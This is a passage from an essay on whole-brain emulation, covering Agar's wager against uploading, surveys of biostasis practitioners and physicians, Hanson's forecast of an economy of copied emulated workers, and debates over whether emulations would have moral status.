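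Levy also points out that the only decision anyone faces now is whether to fund research. A man in his fifties might learn bridge, which he doesn't enjoy now, because he expects to enjoy it when he retires. People could likewise invest in uploading in case they come to want it. Agar replies that the man can picture his retirement as a human life with friends in it, whereas a person who pays for uploading research can't picture the life she is paying for and might not be there to live it.

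### Dying patients, gradual replacement and copies

Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for someone with a terminal illness. If her last months are worth 10 to her and a successful upload is worth 1,000, she should accept any risk of failure below 99%. Danaher thinks it therefore doesn't matter whether life extension is likely to arrive before uploading, as Agar predicts, because by the time a patient has to choose, her doctors either can save her or can't. Agar's prediction could still matter to a patient whose doctors can offer a few more years, because she might live to see a better treatment.

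A healthy woman has another reason to refuse that doesn't depend on Searle's argument. If she can upload next year on the same terms, waiting gives her another year of certain life and still lets her upload later. She loses only if she has a fatal accident in the meantime or the offer is withdrawn. Even someone who trusted the procedure might sensibly wait until her health began to fail.

Danaher says Agar's argument is about copying a brain, not replacing it gradually. But in his 2011 article, Agar also applies it to gradual replacement, at the point when chips take over from neurons as the main basis of a person's mind. Agar would let surgeons replace outlying parts, such as those that process visual information, but wants them to stop well before the parts responsible for conscious thought.

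Gradual replacement may remove one risk if Weber is right that it preserves the original brain. The woman's chance of failure would then fall from 52% to 20%. If she put s at 600, the threshold would be 40%, so she should accept gradual replacement and refuse the scan.

She would have trouble knowing when to stop, though, because asking her whether anything was missing has the same problem as Schneider's chip test. Agar suggests that if surgeons replaced the part of her brain that does arithmetic, she might notice nothing even if Searle is right, because the implant would still deliver the answer to the conscious part of her mind. He compares further replacements to Alzheimer's disease. Patients often discover what they have lost when they fail at something they used to do, but the woman would never fail, so she would have no sign that her mind was shrinking.

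A scan that left her brain intact would avoid the wager, since she would keep s whatever happened. On Olson's view she would also gain nothing for herself, because the emulation would enjoy the prize. Talking to it would not help her decide about a destructive scan later, since it would call itself conscious whether or not Searle was right. Agar objects to such copies on social grounds. He expects their powers to grow ever faster while those of biological people grow slowly or not at all, and he doubts that the two groups could live together on stable terms, which is a danger to everyone else as well as to her.

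### What practitioners and doctors think

Some people already face a version of this choice. Several hundred have had their bodies or brains preserved after death, by cooling or with chemicals, in the hope of being revived. The practice is called biostasis or cryonics, and emulation is one proposed method of revival.

*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a questionnaire sent to 46 people who work or have worked in the field, 22 of whom answered. One question was whether the best possible emulation of themselves, or of somebody they knew who had signed up for biostasis, would be revival and allow experience to continue.

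| Answer | Respondents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards yes | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean towards no | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 | 18% |

So 73% at least leaned towards yes, but the respondents were not a neutral group. McKenzie and colleagues recruited them through speakers at a biostasis conference and through their own contacts, and they warn that people who chose this career are probably optimistic about it. Several of the researchers themselves work for preservation organisations. For comparison, the paper cites a survey of philosophers about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person and builds a replica elsewhere, in which 40.1% thought the person would die and 35.2% thought she would survive.

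On average, the practitioners also gave a 62% chance that emulation would someday be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. One of them remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. If so, a survey of emulations would mostly find the beliefs those people held before they were emulated.

Doctors are more sceptical about preservation. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) surveyed 334 American physicians through a paid online panel in October 2025. Some 27.9% found it plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival, and 47.0% found it implausible.

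The physicians also considered an imagined patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with scans and biopsies showing that her brain was intact down to its synapses and key molecules. Their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that her brain still held much of the information behind her long-term memory and personality, so that reviving her might one day be possible. Neuroscientists in an earlier survey had given a median of 40% to a similar question. Real patients may do worse, because preservation can legally begin only after death, and delay damages the brain.

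This question was about whether information survives. It didn't cover emulation or whether the revived patient would be the same person, although a few physicians raised that doubt in their comments. The 25.5% is therefore an estimate of only one of several things that would have to go right.

Suppose a dying woman accepts the physicians' figure of 25.5%, thinks there is an even chance that anyone will ever build and run her emulation, and keeps her earlier estimate of 48% that it would think and be her. Her chance of success is 0.255 × 0.5 × 0.48, or about 6%. She will die whether or not she pays for preservation, so s is only the value of what else she could do with the money. She should leave the money to her sister if doing so is worth more to her than 6% of the value of a successful upload.

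## An economy of emulated workers

The dying woman needs to know whether her emulation would think and whether it would be her. A law firm hiring the emulation would only need to know whether it could do the work. The same is true of economists forecasting what emulations would do to jobs and wages, so Searle's argument hardly affects their forecasts. It matters much more to anyone asking whether a world full of emulations would be a good one.

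The best-known forecast comes from Robin Hanson, the economist who replied to Mandelbaum. He published it in 1994 and expanded it into a book, *The Age of Em*, in 2016. ("Em" is short for emulation.)

### The copied lawyer

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines that somebody offers to pay for a second copy of an emulated contract lawyer. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, while the copy would start with nothing. She might still agree if she thought the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. Unlike a child, the copy could start work at once, and if wages were high, it could even borrow the money to buy its own computer and repay the loan from its earnings.

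Suppose human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and a copy needs $20,000 a year to cover its running costs and its loan. As long as lawyers earn well above $20,000, lenders can profit by funding another copy. Each new copy adds competition, which pushes wages down towards $20,000. Hanson points out that a few lawyers willing to be copied would be enough to cause this, and that a large share of all contract lawyers could end up as copies of one woman.

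Total output would still rise. If there were ten times as many lawyers, each earning a fifth as much, their combined pay would double. Hanson expects the same in many other trades, and he expects the number of emulations to grow as fast as factories could build computers for them. Humans who lived on wages would lose, but those who owned shares in the firms that lent to emulations could stop working and get richer. He therefore advises people to invest their savings in assets like mutual funds and real estate.

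Hanson also expects competition to change what emulations are like. Lenders would favour people who work hard for little pay and value life even when it is hard, so these people would have the most copies. Lenders would also favour people who don't much mind being switched off. Most people would see ending a week-old copy as death, but some might consider it no worse than forgetting what happened at a party.

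This forecast assumes that people will emulate brains before they can write software as intelligent as a human. In *The Age of Em*, a talk on the same subject as the book, Hanson said AI researchers typically told him that their field had come 5 to 10% of the way to human abilities in 20 years. At that rate, the rest would take two to four centuries. That pace now looks much too slow. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the median forecast on the website Metaculus for the first general AI system was 2033. If such systems arrive first and cost less to run, firms may have little use for emulated lawyers.

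In his book, Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand, as Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson. A reviewer for Econlib (2016) was willing to assume the technology but thought Hanson's reasoning from it wasn't rigorous.

### What the forecast needs

Hanson's forecast requires only that an emulation act, in his words, "just as if it feels". It doesn't depend on emulations having minds, even though he describes them as "willing" to work and says that they "value" life. In the forecast, a copy is willing to work for $20,000 if it signs the contract and does the job, and a lender only has to know whether the copy will keep working and repaying. Selection doesn't require minds either, since bacteria can evolve resistance to antibiotics without wanting to survive.

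Searle accepts that a robot without any understanding could behave just like a person. So even if he is right and emulations would understand nothing, they could still drive down wages and raise output. Mandelbaum's doubt that emulations would be motivated to work undermines the forecast only if they would behave differently from people.

One of Hanson's conclusions does depend on whether emulations have minds, though. He argues that emulation could make almost everyone better off, and that falling pay per copy wouldn't be bad for the emulations, because they would have chosen many poorer copies over a single richer one. If they have no thoughts, they haven't chosen anything, and nothing is good or bad for them. Human shareholders would still gain, but a count of winners that included ten billion emulations would be mostly wrong.

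### Loans and promises

Suppose the copied lawyer borrows money to pay for her computer and says, "I'll repay you in ten years." A court could enforce the loan whether or not she understood it. Companies already own property, borrow money and face lawsuits, though few people think they have experiences. Lenders mainly need a borrower who reliably responds to the threat of losing money. An emulation would do that even if, as Searle's view implies, nobody understood its contracts the way directors understand a company's.

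Hanson's advice about how to treat emulations is similarly practical. He warns that treating them as property might be especially unwise, because groups that live apart from the rest of society are more likely to rebel. A rebellion by emulations that understood nothing would be just as dangerous. He also suggests that courts could hold all copies of a person responsible for what any one of them does, and that the copies could insure themselves against one another's fines. This could deter crime as long as emulations act to avoid fines.

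But a promise is more than a reliable sign of what someone will do. To promise, the lawyer has to mean that she will repay and that the lender can hold her to it. If none of her states has content, she hasn't promised anything, so if she stops paying, the lender loses money but nobody has betrayed him. Likewise, an employer who offers her Sunday off and then changes his mind hasn't let anyone down. Consciousness seems to matter less here, because a person who felt nothing while making a promise would still have to keep it.

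### The emulated mouse

Consciousness matters much more for cruelty. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers animals as well as people, since scientists will probably emulate animals first. He thinks the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy. Roughly, if it is wrong to do something to a mouse, people should assume it is wrong to do the same to an emulated mouse.

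Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes two of his remarks about this, which give different reasons. He says that someone who pinches an emulated mouse's tail has the same cruel impulse as someone who pinches a real one. This criticism of the person could be fair even if the emulation felt nothing. He also says that people should avoid making an emulation suffer if they can, which matters only if the emulation might be conscious. According to Gizmodo, he suggests giving virtual mice virtual painkillers and a good quality of life. *Can software suffer?*, a press release about his paper, lists further questions, including when it is acceptable to "kill" or revive an emulation.

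Researchers lose little by taking precautions like these in a laboratory, even if the mouse they spare feels nothing. But if a country gives the vote to a billion emulations that have no interests, its citizens may lose control of their government for nobody's benefit. If the emulations do have interests and the country refuses them any rights, it may enslave a billion people. Hanson imagines thieves who steal a copy of an emulation, make millions more copies, and torture them into working, all without leaving physical evidence. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, says philosophers have paid less attention to this kind of vulnerability than to other problems with conscious emulations.

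### Wants and feelings

*The Interests of Digital Minds*, a text on Nick Bostrom's website, compares kicking over a pile of pebbles with kicking a dog. Nobody can wrong the pebbles, because they feel no pain and have no preferences for a kick to frustrate. The dog has both feelings and preferences. An emulation might have only one of these, and the example doesn't show whether that would be enough for someone to wrong it.

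| | It has feelings | It has no feelings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It wants things | It can suffer, and others can frustrate its plans | Others can frustrate its plans, but it can't suffer |
| It wants nothing | It can suffer, but it has no plans | Nobody can harm it, any more than the pebbles |

Suppose the emulated lawyer saves for years to buy her sister a flat, and her employer steals the money. If she has wants but no feelings, the theft causes her no distress, but she doesn't get what she worked for. The employer has harmed her if a life goes well when a person gets what she wants, but not if only experiences are good or bad for a person. An emulation that felt constant dread about nothing in particular would have no plans for anyone to frustrate, but leaving it running would still be cruel.

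The first case in the second column is possible only if something without experience can want things, which Searle denies. On his view, an emulation that has only its program wants nothing, like the pebbles.

Schwitzgebel and Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them. They think there could be artificial beings that don't differ from humans in any relevant way. They leave open whether the ability to reason or the ability to feel pain and pleasure matters most, but they think only psychological and social properties are directly relevant. On their view, being made of silicon wouldn't in itself lower an emulation's moral standing. Searle could accept this and still say that the emulation lacks the relevant psychology.

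Philosophers haven't agreed on which psychological properties matter for moral status either. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that some deny that consciousness is necessary for it, and some deny that consciousness is sufficient. For example, if everything is conscious, including pebbles, but pebbles have no moral status, then consciousness isn't sufficient.

### A rich society with nobody in it

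Even if emulations have interests, it is unclear how to count them. Hanson expects that "one man, one vote" would need substantial changes, presumably because a candidate could copy a million supporters just before an election. He also describes emulations seven millimetres tall that think about 260 times faster than humans. One that enjoyed its life would have about 260 subjective years of enjoyment per calendar year. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* calls a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources a "super-beneficiary", and notes that uploaded people might have some of the same advantages. If well-being is the aim, such a being might have a stronger claim to electricity than a human does, but it has no claim if it feels nothing and wants nothing.

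In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious or has welfare that matters morally, which he calls "a Disneyland with no children". Hanson's economy could become like this even if all his forecasts about output and wages were correct. Emulated lawyers would still negotiate contracts and tell one another that life was good. Hanson expects people who don't have many copies made of themselves to leave rich descendants who are a shrinking share of the population. Those descendants would benefit from the wealth while they lived, but nobody would benefit if emulations replaced them entirely and had no minds.

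If the emulations had wants but no feelings, people would disagree about whether the society was empty. Its projects could succeed or fail, which is enough for welfare on some views but not on others. It would be worse if the emulations were conscious and miserable, which is also possible. Even if competition favoured emulations that value life when it is hard, lenders would be choosing them for their work and repayments, not for how they felt. A functionalist can reply that an emulation that works eagerly and never tries to leave is unlikely to be miserable, because its feelings depend on the same inner states as its behaviour. But many people work hard for years at jobs they hate.

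### What experts expect

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, so it was mainly about feeling rather than mental content.

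| Question | Median estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Could a brain simulation have experiences, in principle? | 88% |
| Could a machine-learning system have them, in principle? | 70% |
| Will the first digital mind be a brain simulation? | 15% |
| Will the first digital mind be a machine-learning system? | 50% |
| Could a computer have welfare but no capacity for experience? | 10% |

The respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, but not the most likely to come first. Some pointed out that machine learning attracts far more investment and that earlier brain-simulation projects had missed their goals. The last figure suggests most respondents think having wants without feelings isn't enough for welfare. But Caviola and Saad say few addressed the published arguments for the opposite view, and some admitted they hadn't thought about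 the question.

They also warn that the sample probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously, since most respondents had some connection to communities such as effective altruism or AI safety. For comparison, they cite a 2020 survey in which about 36% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness. Someone can reject functionalism and still think an emulation might be conscious, but philosophers in general would probably be less confident of this than the people in the sample.

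Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to predict public opinion ten years later. In the median estimates, 50% of citizens would support basic protection from harm for digital minds, and 30% would support civil rights such as self-ownership. Respondents also gave a 70% chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently demand civil rights. An emulated person might well demand them whether or not she was conscious, because the original would have.

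Even if experts agreed that emulations have experiences, the public might remain doubtful. Caviola and Saad describe a 2025 study in which Ladak and Caviola asked people to imagine that all relevant experts were sure that certain very humanlike systems, such as whole-brain emulations, had experiences. Most people still doubted that the systems would have much experience.
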